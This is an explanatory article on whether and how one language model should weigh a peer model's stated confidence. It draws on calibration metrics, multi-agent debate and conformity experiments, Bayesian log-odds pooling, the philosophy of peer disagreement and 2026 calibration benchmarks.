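# When one language model should defer to another model's stated confidence

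## What it means to defer to another model's confidence

Language models increasingly work in groups, where one checks another's draft or several answer the same question and compare results. A model often receives another model's answer and stated confidence. Researchers usually call the other model a peer, even if it is a copy of the same model. A model defers when it adopts a peer's answer, or moves its own probability towards the peer's, because the peer holds that view.

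Suppose two models are asked which of two treaties, A or B, came into force first. One answers A with 70% confidence, and its peer answers B with 90%. Since there are only two options, 90% for B is the same as 10% for A, so the models have given 70% and 10% for the same claim. The first model can keep its answer, switch to B, or settle in between, for instance by still choosing A but with confidence just above 50%. The peer's higher confidence appears to favor B, and probability theory has a rule for combining the two numbers, but the rule requires accurate probabilities. Whether the peer's 90% is accurate depends on where the number came from and how often the peer is right when it states 90% confidence.

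### Where the number comes from

*Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio, 2026) sorts the existing ways of estimating a model's confidence into three families.

The simplest way to get a confidence estimate from a model is to ask for one, and the model's answer is its stated confidence. In *Confidence Bench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked models to answer each four-option question with a letter and a confidence from 0 to 100, where 25 meant a pure guess. A model can also state its confidence in words. The prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) offered ten phrases, from "No chance" for anything under 10% to "Almost certain" for anything above 90%.

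A second method calculates confidence from the probabilities a model assigns to the words of its answer. A language model writes one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time, and computes a probability for every candidate token before it picks one. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, took the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, so that a long answer would not score lower just because it is long. This score measures how likely the model was to write those words, which is not quite how likely they are to be true, and it changes with the text before the answer. Kim and Kang tested five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that set a model's size), keeping the answers fixed and changing the text before them. The average score was 0.149 when the answer followed the bare question and 0.732 when it followed the prompt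 that had originally produced it.

The remaining methods measure confidence by running the model on the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and counting how often the answers agree. If treaty B is the answer in eight of ten samples, the confidence is 80%.

*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compared three measures of confidence on the same questions: stated confidence, sampling agreement and a signal from the models' internal activity. Stated confidence was nearly uncorrelated with the other two (0.086, where 1 would mean an identical ranking). Even two ways of asking for it, as a number from 0 to 100 and as a choice among five verbal labels, correlated at only 0.126. The models gave a number of 90 or more in 13,121 of 15,000 replies, yet they chose to pass on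 26.8% of those questions when a wrong answer lost two points and a right one earned one. A stated "90%" from such a model is close to a default reply. Ghosh and colleagues tested only Qwen2.5 models of up to 7 billion parameters, but stronger models can do better. ffrench-Constant and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 used the full range of numbers and that its stated confidence clearly separated its right answers from its wrong ones.

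Stated confidence is flawed, but it is usually the only kind a peer gets. Companies have been restricting access to token probabilities. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) lists what each company's interface returns. OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 gave the probabilities of the 20 likeliest tokens, GPT-5 gave none, and GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 give at most five, and only in some configurations. Google withdrew them with Gemini 3.0 Pro, and Anthropic has never offered them for Claude. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026) reports that requesting them from a model called Astra returned an error. Sampling agreement remains possible in principle, but it requires paying for extra runs, and a message from a peer normally contains one answer. A stated number can be included in that message as ordinary text. Losing token probabilities may also matter less than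 it once did. In Hsiao's tests on judging summaries, a carefully prompted stated score from GPT-5-generation models worked better on subjective criteria than a score computed from token probabilities.

### Calibration and discrimination

A model's confidence can be good in two separate ways. It is calibrated if it matches accuracy, so that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. It discriminates if it is higher on right answers than on wrong ones.

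The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error, or ECE. The researcher sorts n answers into bins by confidence (0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on), and compares average confidence with accuracy in each bin:

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / n) × |cₖ − aₖ|

Here nₖ is the number of answers in bin k, cₖ is their average confidence, and aₖ is the share that are right. An ECE of zero is perfect. The choice of bins affects the result. In one comparison by Ghosh and colleagues, moving from ten bins to fifteen raised the ECE of the same set of scores from 0.034 to 0.050.

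The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared distance between the confidence pᵢ and the outcome yᵢ, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1/n) × Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

The Brier score rewards both calibration and discrimination, and lower scores are better. It is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a model gets its best expected score by reporting the probability it actually assigns. A model that guesses randomly among four options and reports 25% confidence scores 0.1875 on average.

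AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination alone. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect.

To see how these come apart, suppose that three peers each answer ten questions and each get six right.

| Confidence the peer states | ECE (ten bins) | Brier | AUROC |
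|---|---|---|---|
| 60% on all ten answers | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 100% on five right answers; 20% on the other five, one of them right | 0 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 99% on the six right answers; 95% on the four wrong ones | 0.37 | 0.36 | 1.00 |

The peer that always says 60% is perfectly calibrated, but its stated confidence is useless for deciding which of its ten answers to accept because it shows only the peer's average accuracy. The numbers from the peer that says 99% or 95% are badly misleading at face value, yet anyone who knew which number it gives to right answers and which to wrong ones could separate them perfectly.

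Real models fall between these extremes. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) reviewed published results on factual questions and found AUROC mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. In its simulation of a calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% required discarding 52% of the correct answers. A low ECE can hide how poorly confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. On 842 questions that had every kind of score, Ghosh and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.033 for stated confidence and 0.068 for sampling agreement, but stated confidence had the worse Brier score (0.171 against 0.147). Stated confidence stayed close to the models' average accuracy of 28%, which kept its ECE low but did little to show which answers were right.

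AUROC usually compares answers to different questions. This matters more for deference than for most uses of confidence, because a model facing a disagreement has to compare two answers to the same question. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) simulates an estimator whose confidence depends only on how hard each question is, not on the answer. The estimator had a perfect ECE and an AUROC of 0.83. If a peer's confidence worked this way, it could show how easy the treaty question is, but not whether A or B is correct. Kim and Kang found signs of this in real models. When they supplied an answer and had the model write only the probability, stated confidence barely separated a correct answer from a plausible wrong one, and tended to favour the model's own wrong answers.

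### A round of debate

Much of the evidence on deference comes from multi-agent debate. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced this procedure with copies of ChatGPT.

1. Each model answers the question alone and shows its reasoning.
2. A program copies each model's response into the prompts of the others.
3. Each model reads its peers' responses and writes an updated answer.
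4. The program repeats the exchange for a set number of rounds, then takes a final answer, typically by majority vote.

In one example, a treasure chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One copy of the model counted 225 gems, and the other counted 595, the correct total. After reading the other solution, the first copy corrected its number of rubies but subtracted an extra 35 from the emeralds and got 560. It answered 595 in the next round.

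On arithmetic problems, three copies of the 2023 ChatGPT reached 81.8% accuracy after two rounds of debate, compared with 67.0% for one copy alone and 69.0% for a majority vote without debate. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) treats a plain vote as debate with zero rounds, and found that the vote accounts for most of the gain on later open models.

Du and colleagues had the models exchange solutions but did not ask for a confidence figure. Later versions add one. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) ran teams of ten copies of a model. Each copy read its peers' final answers, their stated confidence from 0 to 100, and their reasoning cut to about 140 tokens, with the most confident peer listed first. They also ran a reflection control, in which each model revised its answer the same number of times without seeing any peers. Without this control, a changed answer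 could be due to either the peers' influence or the extra attempt.

### Answer, confidence, track record, argument

A peer's message in a debate can give a model several reasons to change its answer, and each needs a different justification. A model that defers to the answer alone counts it as a vote, which makes sense if the peer is right often enough. A model that defers to stated confidence gives that vote more weight at 90% than at 60%, which helps only if the peer is right more often when it states higher confidence.

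A track record, meaning the peer's measured accuracy on earlier questions of the same kind, can be used to correct its stated confidence. If the peer's past answers at 90% were right 65% of the time, then its 90% on the treaty question should be read as about 65%. Elahi and colleagues fitted such a correction to each model in their pairs of open models, which ranged from 3 to 32 billion parameters, before combining any answers. However, somebody must have kept the record, and a model that encounters an unfamiliar peer in the middle of a task has none.

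Deference is harder to identify when the peer gives an argument. If a model changes its answer because it checked the peer's steps and found them sound, it is not strictly deferring, since who wrote the steps makes no difference. If it changes its answer without being able to check them, it is trusting the peer. Transcripts do not always show which happened. In the treasure-chest example, the first copy's last message agrees with the other copy but contains no new calculation.

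Experiments can partly separate these reasons. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, showed 23 open models of 14 to 70 billion parameters a scripted group of peers who all gave the same wrong answer. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the models abandoned 22.8% of their correct answers for the group's when the peers only stated it, 24.9% when the peers added a one-line reason, and 18.6% when the peers said they were certain. Claiming certainty made the peers less persuasive, though it is not the same as stating a figure such as 90%. Being persuaded by an argument does not necessarily make a model more accurate either. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) identifies 487 cases in which a model kept its answer after reflecting alone and after seeing only its peers' answers, but adopted a peer's answer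 after reading the peers' reasoning. The model went from wrong to right in 146 cases, from right to wrong in 166, and from one wrong answer to another in 175.

### Following a wrong peer, ignoring a right one

The model in the treaty case can make the mistake of switching from A to B when A is correct, or of keeping A when B is correct. Hussain and Nielbo measure how well a model avoids each mistake. Each model first answers all the questions alone. For the questions it got right, its peers then unanimously give a wrong answer, and resistance is the share on which it keeps its correct answer. For the questions it got wrong, its peers unanimously give the right answer, and receptivity is the share on which it adopts that answer. Conformity is the rate at which a model switches to its peers' answer because they gave it. A model that abandons its correct answer has not necessarily conformed,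 since under pressure it sometimes gives a third answer or declines to choose.

Neither resistance nor receptivity is a useful measure on its own, because a model that never changes its answer has perfect resistance and no receptivity, and one that copies every peer has the reverse. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) found that peers misled models more easily than they corrected them. Unanimously wrong peers raised the rate of harmful changes by 47.3 percentage points, while unanimously right peers raised the rate of helpful changes by 18.8.

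The effect of the two rates on accuracy depends on how often each model is right. Suppose a model and its peer disagree on 100 two-option questions, and the model is right on 40 of them and the peer on 60. The model then answers 40 × resistance + 60 × receptivity questions correctly. It would get 40 right by never switching and 60 by always switching. With a resistance of 70% and a receptivity of 60%, it gets 64 right, so it does better by switching selectively than by always switching, even though its peer is right more often.

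The sum of the resistance and receptivity rates shows whether a model switches selectively. If it switched at random, regardless of the question or the peer, the two rates would add up to 100%. Hussain and Nielbo's models averaged 74.9% resistance and 59.6% receptivity on MMLU, and 17.8% resistance and 94.3% receptivity on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, so both sums exceed 100%. The scripted peers used the same wording whether they were right or wrong, so the selectivity must have come from what the models themselves knew about the questions.

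## What theory says about updating on a peer's stated probability

In the treaty example, one model assigns a 70% probability to treaty A having come into force first, and its peer answers B with 90% confidence. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, determines how far the first model should move. The peer's message is the evidence, and its strength depends on how much more often the peer sends such a message when B is correct than when A is.

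### Adding log-odds

Write p for the first model's own probability for A, and m for the peer's message "B, 90%". In terms of odds (the probability of A divided by the probability of B), Bayes' rule is:

P(A | m) / P(B | m) = p / (1 − p) × P(m | A) / P(m | B)

The last fraction is called the likelihood ratio. The message does not contain it, but the peer's track record can supply it. Let a be the share of the peer's past answers at 90% that were right. If A and B were equally likely before either model considered the question, the message is a / (1 − a) times as likely when B is correct as when A is. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, with a minus sign here because the peer supports B:

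new log-odds of A = log(p / (1 − p)) − log(a / (1 − a))

With natural logarithms, the first model's 70% for A is 0.85 in log-odds, and the peer's 90% for B is 2.20. If the peer's answers at 90% are right 90% of the time, the log-odds for A become 0.85 − 2.20 = −1.35, or a probability of 21%. The first model should switch to B, but with 79% confidence rather than 90%, because its own evidence favored A. If the peer's answers at 90% are right only 60% of the time, the same message lowers the log-odds for A by only 0.41, so the first model should stay with A at 61%.

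The first model's own stated confidence needs the same correction. Suppose the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right only 55% of the time, and those the peer gives with 90% confidence are right 60% of the time. The probability of A is then 0.45, so B is again the better answer.

In *Updating on the Credences of Others*, Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016) defend a version of this rule, called Upco, that uses the peer's stated probability without adjusting it. (A credence is a degree of belief, from 0 to 1.) They trace the formula to an 1857 article on testimony by the logician George Boole, and offer it as a shortcut for people who cannot work out a full likelihood ratio. Upco gives exactly the same result as Bayes' rule if, for example, the chance that a peer states a probability q is proportional to q when the claim is true and to 1 − q when it is false.

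Easwaran and colleagues add corrections for biased peers. For a basketball fan who overrates the home team, they move the point at which a report counts as neutral. If the fan's neutral point is 60%, a report of 60% should leave the listener's probability unchanged. This correction suits a bias toward one particular outcome. A language model that states 90% for almost everything overrates whichever answer it picks, so its log-odds should be shrunk instead. Multiplying them by about 0.18 turns 90% into 60%. The same multiplier turns 99% into 70%, which is right only if the model's answers at 99% are correct 70% of the time. Using a separate accuracy figure for each confidence level avoids this problem but takes more data.

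Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose the same approach for systems that coordinate several language models. A separate controller would treat each model's message as an observation and learn from past outcomes how informative such messages are. The models themselves need not reason in a Bayesian way. If a model reports its chance of success, the controller would calibrate that number against results before using it.

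### Counting the shared prior once

Two models trained on similar text may both lean toward A before either has done any work on the question. That common starting point, the shared prior, is already part of both models' probabilities, so adding their log-odds counts it twice. The remedy is to subtract it once. If r is the probability of A that the peer's message supports, given its track record on questions with that prior, and π is the shared prior, then:

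new log-odds of A = log-odds(p) + log-odds(r) − log-odds(π)

Suppose both models state 70% for A, and both are only repeating a shared prior of 70%. Adding their log-odds and subtracting the prior's gives 0.85 + 0.85 − 0.85 = 0.85, so the combined estimate stays at 70%. Without the subtraction it would rise to 84%, even though neither model has any evidence beyond the prior.

Easwaran and colleagues give the example of friends planning a Saturday at a beach where it is sunny 80% of the time. If one friend says the chance of sun is 80%, the others learn nothing new about Saturday, because that is already the base rate. If one says 80% and two say 90% after separately looking for evidence, the combined probability is 95%. This is calculated by multiplying the three friends' odds and dividing by the prior odds twice, because all three estimates include the prior and it should count only once.

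The formula also shows when a model should defer completely. If the first model has no evidence beyond the shared prior, then p equals π, the two terms cancel, and only the peer's corrected probability remains. A model should adopt a peer's probability outright if the peer has used all of the model's evidence and more, but it should still give its own probability some weight if it has evidence that the peer lacks.

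### Shared errors

The log-odds rule assumes that, given the correct answer, one model's mistakes carry no information about the other's. Suppose two models answer two-option questions with 80% and 70% accuracy. If their errors are independent, both are right on 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of questions. If they tend to fail on the same questions, they also tend to succeed on the same ones, so both might be right on 65% of questions even though each model's accuracy is unchanged.

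| Outcome | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Only the stronger model right | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Only the weaker model right | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Both wrong | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Chance that an agreed answer is right | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Chance that the stronger model is right when they disagree | 0.63 | 0.75 |

Shared errors make agreement less informative. With them, an agreed answer is right 81% of the time, barely more often than the stronger model's answer alone. Shared errors also give the stronger model more reason to keep its answer in a disagreement, because the weaker model is seldom right when the stronger one is wrong. If both models were right on the same 70% of questions, the largest overlap possible, the stronger model would be right in every disagreement. An agreed answer would then be right only 78% of the time, so agreement from the weaker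 model should slightly lower the stronger model's confidence.

A peer's overall accuracy does not settle who is right in a dispute, because disagreements are a selected sample, and a peer with an excellent record can do badly on them. Agolli (2026), in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, constructs an example of an AI agent that assesses its own conclusions. One process decides which conclusions to keep and another judges whether they are justified, each using information that the other lacks. The judging process is right in 920 of 1,000 cases, but it is wrong in 57 of the 101 cases where it rejects a conclusion that the agent keeps.

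With more than two options, agreement is usually stronger evidence that an answer is right, because two models that are both wrong can choose different wrong answers. In the independent case above, suppose there are four options and each model's errors are spread evenly over the three wrong ones. The models agree on a wrong answer only 2% of the time, and an agreed answer is right 97% of the time. This advantage disappears if both models tend to choose the same wrong answer.

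A single confidence figure is also harder to use when there are more than two options. The general rule multiplies the two models' probabilities for each option and rescales the products to sum to one, so it needs the peer's probability for every option. Easwaran and colleagues show how using a single figure can go wrong. In their example, you have no idea when Bob's birthday is, and Alice tells you that it is either April 8 or April 9, with a 50% chance of each. If you apply the two-option rule to whether it is April 8, her 50% has no effect and your probability stays at 1 in 365.

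### Three copies against one peer

Suppose three copies of a model each give A 70%, and a different model gives B 90%. All the numbers are calibrated, and neither treaty was favored in advance. If the four answers are independent, the copies contribute 3 × 0.847 = 2.54 in log-odds to A, and the other model contributes 2.20 to B, so A's probability is 59%. If the copies are exact duplicates, they count as one source, and A's probability drops to 21%, as in the original example.

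Real copies fall in between. Easwaran and colleagues suggest giving partly dependent peers a weight below one, so that five peers worth only three independent ones would each get a weight of 3/5. The three copies outweigh the other model only if they are worth at least 2.6 independent sources. Suppose each copy's evidence is like a noisy measurement with normally distributed errors, and the errors of any two copies have a correlation of ρ. Then n copies are worth n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent sources. A correlation of 0.08 is enough to make B the better answer. At 0.5, even a thousand copies would be worth less than two independent sources.

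Conversation makes independent opinions dependent. In another of Easwaran and colleagues' examples, one person has a credence of 0.8 and two others have 0.6 each, based on independent evidence. Combining the three gives 0.90. If the two at 0.6 talk first, each rises to 0.69, and a listener who then combines both new numbers with the 0.8 gets 0.95, because this counts each of their opinions twice. The same thing can happen in the second round of a debate between models, when every peer's confidence already reflects what it read in the first. Elahi and colleagues correct for this by multiplying the combined log-odds by a discount fitted to past data.

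### Pooling opinions

Statisticians worked on combining experts' probabilities long before language models existed. Some, including Morris in 1974, treated the experts' opinions as information for a decision maker to update on. Easwaran and colleagues count Upco as a special case of the multiplicative rules that Morris defended. Others looked for a formula to turn a group's probabilities directly into one. The two best known are the linear pool and the logarithmic pool.

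A linear pool is a weighted average of the probabilities. A logarithmic pool raises each probability to the power of its weight, multiplies the results and rescales them. With two options, that amounts to averaging the log-odds. Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026), in *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?*, for instance, use a logarithmic pool to model how scientists absorb their colleagues' beliefs. The weights in both pools normally add up to one. Here is how the pools, with equal weights, compare with adding the log-odds:

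| Two probabilities for A | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool | Sum of log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 and 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| 0.70 and 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| 0.97 and 0.96 | 0.965 | 0.965 | 0.999 |
| 0.70 and 0.001 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.002 |

Neither pool can give a result outside the range of its inputs, so neither can treat agreement as further evidence. This is correct when the sources are duplicates, but not when they are independent. The logarithmic pool does count a shared prior exactly once, because its weights add up to one. Weights that add up to between one and the number of sources allow for partial overlap, but the shared prior must then be handled separately.

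Another defect of linear pooling is that the result can depend on the order in which someone meets their peers. Someone at 0.3 who averages with a peer at 0.5 and then with one at 0.8 ends at 0.60, but the opposite order gives 0.525. Averaging can also create correlations that nobody believes in. Suppose two people agree that two coin flips are independent, but one thinks each coin has a 1/3 chance of heads and the other thinks 2/3. Averaging their probabilities for the four possible outcomes makes the flips correlated, so seeing one coin land heads raises the chance of heads on the other. Genest and Zidek surveyed many results of this kind in 1986, including proofs that no reasonable formula can have every property one might want.

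The linear pool is safer when a peer's number is badly wrong. In the last row of the table, a peer's stated 99.9% for B almost eliminates A under the log-odds rule, but linear pooling leaves A at 35%. If a peer has no track record and often reports near-certainty, a crude average may do less damage than the correct formula with a false input. This compromise is unnecessary when the peer's accuracy at that confidence level is known.

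### The philosophical dispute

Philosophers have asked a closely related question about people: how should you respond when someone as competent as you, with the same evidence, reaches the opposite conclusion? They call such a person an epistemic peer, which is a stronger notion than a peer model. In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2007) says you count someone as your epistemic peer on a question if you think the two of you would be equally likely to be mistaken if you disagreed.

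Elga defends the equal weight view, on which you should give an epistemic peer's conclusion the same weight as your own. In his main argument, you are confident that horse A won a race, and your equally reliable friend is just as confident that horse B did. If you could reasonably be 70% sure that you were right, the same would hold for every later disagreement, and after 100 of them you would expect to have been right in about 70. You could then conclude that you were the better judge without ever learning who won a race. Elga finds this absurd, even if you are the better judge, because comparing your verdicts with your friend's gives you no evidence of it.

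Kelly (2010), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, denies that splitting the difference is right in general, though he accepts that it looks right for horse races and for two equally good thermometers that read 68 and 72 degrees. On his total evidence view, a reasonable conclusion depends on the original evidence as well as on the two people's opinions of it. If the evidence strongly supports a guilty verdict, and one juror sees this while the other misreads it, their positions are not symmetrical, however confident each feels. Giving their opinions equal weight ignores that only one of them responded to the evidence correctly.

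Elga's bootstrapping argument also works as a reply here. Bootstrapping means using your own disputed judgments as evidence of your own reliability, and the juror who read the evidence correctly cannot cite that fact without relying on the disputed reading. David Christensen, who also defends giving peers substantial weight, turned this into a principle he calls Independence, that when you assess a challenge to a belief, you should not rely on the reasoning behind that belief. Kelly holds that how well each person reasoned still bears on what it is reasonable to believe, whether or not they can prove it to each other.

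Kelly has another objection to equal weight. Suppose your credence is 0.7 and mine is slightly lower, and each of us already accepted that the other's number was a reasonable response to the evidence. Kelly finds it hard to see why learning of the difference should oblige either of us to move. A defender of equal weight can answer that a body of evidence justifies only one exact level of confidence, so one of us was mistaken. Kelly finds that claim less plausible the more finely one measures belief, and equal weight requires fine measurement, since without it an atheist and an agnostic have no midpoint to move to. Elga's general formulation avoids committing to the claim. Under it, your new probability should be the one you would have given the proposition, before thinking it through, on learning how you and your adviser had each evaluated it.

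That formulation makes equal weight much less like averaging than its name suggests. Elga says that your probability of being right should match what you would have expected beforehand, given the circumstances of the disagreement, including how confident each of you was. If you and a friend split a modest restaurant bill, and you get $28 each while your friend gets $280, you can favor your own answer, because you would have expected to be right in a dispute where the other answer looked absurd. For the two models, what matters is how often the first is right when it gives its answer a probability of 70% and its peer gives the opposite answer 90%, which a track record can show.

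Jehle and Fitelson (2009), in *What Is the "Equal Weight View"?*, argue that the most obvious ways of making equal weight precise, including simple averaging, are untenable for a Bayesian. Christensen's own example shows why averaging is a poor reading of the view. A doctor is 97% confident in a drug dosage and learns that an equally qualified colleague independently reached 96% confidence in the same dosage. Averaging would lower the doctor's confidence, but the colleague's answer is a reason to raise it. Easwaran and colleagues add the log-odds instead, which gives 99.9%. Their rule still weighs the two doctors equally, because swapping their numbers would not change the result.

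Agreement should raise confidence less when two people are interpreting the same inconclusive evidence. Easwaran and colleagues imagine two meteorologists who share all their data. Each knows that the data support either a 60% or a 40% chance of rain, and each is 75% sure that the right figure is 60%, so both forecast 55%. Their agreement makes it 90% likely that the data support the higher figure, which raises the forecast to 58%. The forecast cannot exceed 60%, however many colleagues agree. This kind of limit doesn't apply to arithmetic, because the figures on a restaurant bill determine the answer. Two people who calculate it separately share all their evidence, but their agreement can still raise their confidence toward certainty as long as they make mistakes independently. By the same reasoning, two models that agree on a calculation can gain more confidence than two that agree on a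 forecast from the same news reports.

Another objection to the equal weight view is that it is spineless. Some intelligent and informed people disagree with you on almost any controversial question, so you would have to suspend judgment on nearly everything. Elga replies that people rarely count their opponents as epistemic peers on such questions. Someone who thinks a friend is wrong about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants will not expect that friend to be right about abortion. On this view, people should defer most to advisers who share their views on related matters. But those advisers are also the most likely to share their mistakes, so their agreement may be the weakest evidence. Elga says in a note that a full account would have to consider how independently peers reached their conclusions.

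The moderate forms of the two positions are similar, and Worsnip (2014) argues in *What Disagreement about Disagreement?* that they converge. Whether a language model should defer depends largely on whether it has a usable sign that its own reasoning was sound. In Agolli's example, a reviewer warns an agent about 1,000 conclusions, of which 900 are badly founded and 100 are sound. Keeping a sound conclusion earns a point and keeping a bad one loses a point. An agent that always yields to the warning scores 0, and one that never yields scores −800. If the agent has an internal signal that is present for 95% of the sound conclusions and 5% of the bad ones, it scores +50 by keeping only the conclusions that have the signal. Such a signal can therefore sometimes make it better for an agent to keep its conclusion despite a warning. Without one, the agent cannot follow an instruction to trust whoever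 read the evidence correctly, and its best policy is to yield to a reliable critic.

### What a model would have to know

To apply the log-odds rule, a model needs to know the peer's accuracy at each level of stated confidence, how much the two models' mistakes overlap, and the prior they share. A peer's message normally includes none of these. Easwaran and colleagues point out that people lack this information too. When you first meet a professor from a distant university, you may well respect her judgment, but you cannot have formed expectations about her in particular.

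The most direct approach is to keep a record of past disagreements, sorted by both models' confidence, and count who was right. This accounts for shared errors and shared priors automatically, as long as new questions resemble the old ones. But the record has to be large, because ten confidence levels for each model give 100 combinations, and each combination needs about 100 past disagreements to estimate a success rate to within ten percentage points. The log-odds rule needs less data: ten accuracy figures for each model, the prior, and some measure of overlap.

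The overlap in errors is the hardest of these to obtain because measuring it requires both models' answers to the same questions, while measuring one model's accuracy requires only its own answers. Easwaran and colleagues leave open whether any simple formula handles correlated peers correctly, even when the overlap is known. Papamarkou and colleagues still list the problem among the open challenges for systems built from language models.

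## How well stated confidence predicts correct answers

Applying the log-odds rule requires knowing a peer's accuracy at each level of stated confidence. Calibration tests measure this for one model at a time, and in 2026 their results varied widely across models and tasks.

### Frontier models

For ConfidenceBench, ffrench-Constant and colleagues asked 15 models 200 unpublished four-option questions, each three times. The questions were split equally among spatial puzzles, calculations, requests for a particular word in a well-known book, and questions about facts no model could know, such as the color of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. A human volunteer with internet access answered the same questions and had one minute for each.

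| Model | Accuracy | Brier | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.086 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.053 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning effort | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.067 |
| GPT-5, high effort | 75.8% | 0.121 | 0.076 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 72.1% | 0.131 | 0.091 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 70.5% | 0.133 | 0.083 |
| GPT-5, low effort | 74.9% | 0.141 | 0.078 |
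| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.145 | 0.096 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.149 | 0.141 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.8% | 0.183 | 0.110 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.124 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.198 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.227 | 0.188 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.169 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.344 |

The most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Claude Opus 4.6 got about 13 fewer questions right than Gemini 3.1 Pro, but it matched Gemini's Brier score and had a lower ECE. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were almost equally accurate, but their Brier scores were 0.213 and 0.145. Five models scored worse than the random-guessing baseline of 0.1875. One was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, among Google's newest models, so a recent release does not guarantee a better score than random guessing.

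The mix of questions probably makes the better models look better than they are. A model can lower its Brier score by distinguishing calculations from unanswerable questions, but that ability cannot show which model is right when two disagree on the same question.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 and found average confidence of 88% against accuracy of 79%. The gap depended on difficulty. In one task, the model saw a person's sex and current age, guessed the age at death, and stated the probability that the guess was close enough, which was then compared with the true probability from official life tables. When the guess had to be within one year, the models stated 34.2% on average, while the true probability was 9.6%. When it had to be within 20 years, they stated 80.5%, while the true probability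 was 92.0%. Psychologists call this overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones the hard-easy effect, and people show it too. On this task, reasoning models' stated confidence had an average correlation of 0.94 with the true probability, compared with 0.48 for the other models.

*Frontier models need only one text* (2026) tested models from autumn 2026 on the harder and narrower task of naming the author of a story, scientific paper, online comment or peer review.

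| Model | Accuracy | Average stated confidence | Wrong at 80% confidence or more (share of all answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 27.0% | 17.5% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 16.7% | 23.0% | 3.1% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 14.8% | 22.3% | 3.3% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.9% | 13.9% | 1.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5% | 43% | 5.1% |

Fable 5.2 understated its confidence and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash greatly overstated it, so the same number from the two models deserves very different weight.

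A frontier model's stated confidence can also help predict which unsolved problems it will solve. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometry that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling. The model estimated its chance on each one, then attempted the 87 that passed an audit. Its estimates had an AUROC of 0.714, even though the selection had already excluded conjectures it thought it was unlikely to settle.

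### Numbers that hardly vary

A model's stated confidence does a peer the most harm when it is near the maximum for both right and wrong answers. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of question-answering agents, recorded 123 answers that GPT-5.6 Sol gave with confidence of 90 or more. Their average confidence was 98.5, but only 82.9% were right. That average implies odds of about 66 to 1 that an answer is right, while the observed odds were about 5 to 1. Almost all of the model's answers fell in this range, so a peer could learn little from its confidence about which ones were wrong.

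Claude Fable 5 varied its confidence more on the same test. It was right on 94.8% of the 97 answers it gave at 90 or above, but on only 65% of the 20 it gave in the 80s. On this test, a difference like that between 86 and 94, which a peer might dismiss as noise, corresponded to a large difference in accuracy. The pattern held when the test buried the relevant evidence, with accuracy of 88.9% in the higher range and 65.4% in the lower.

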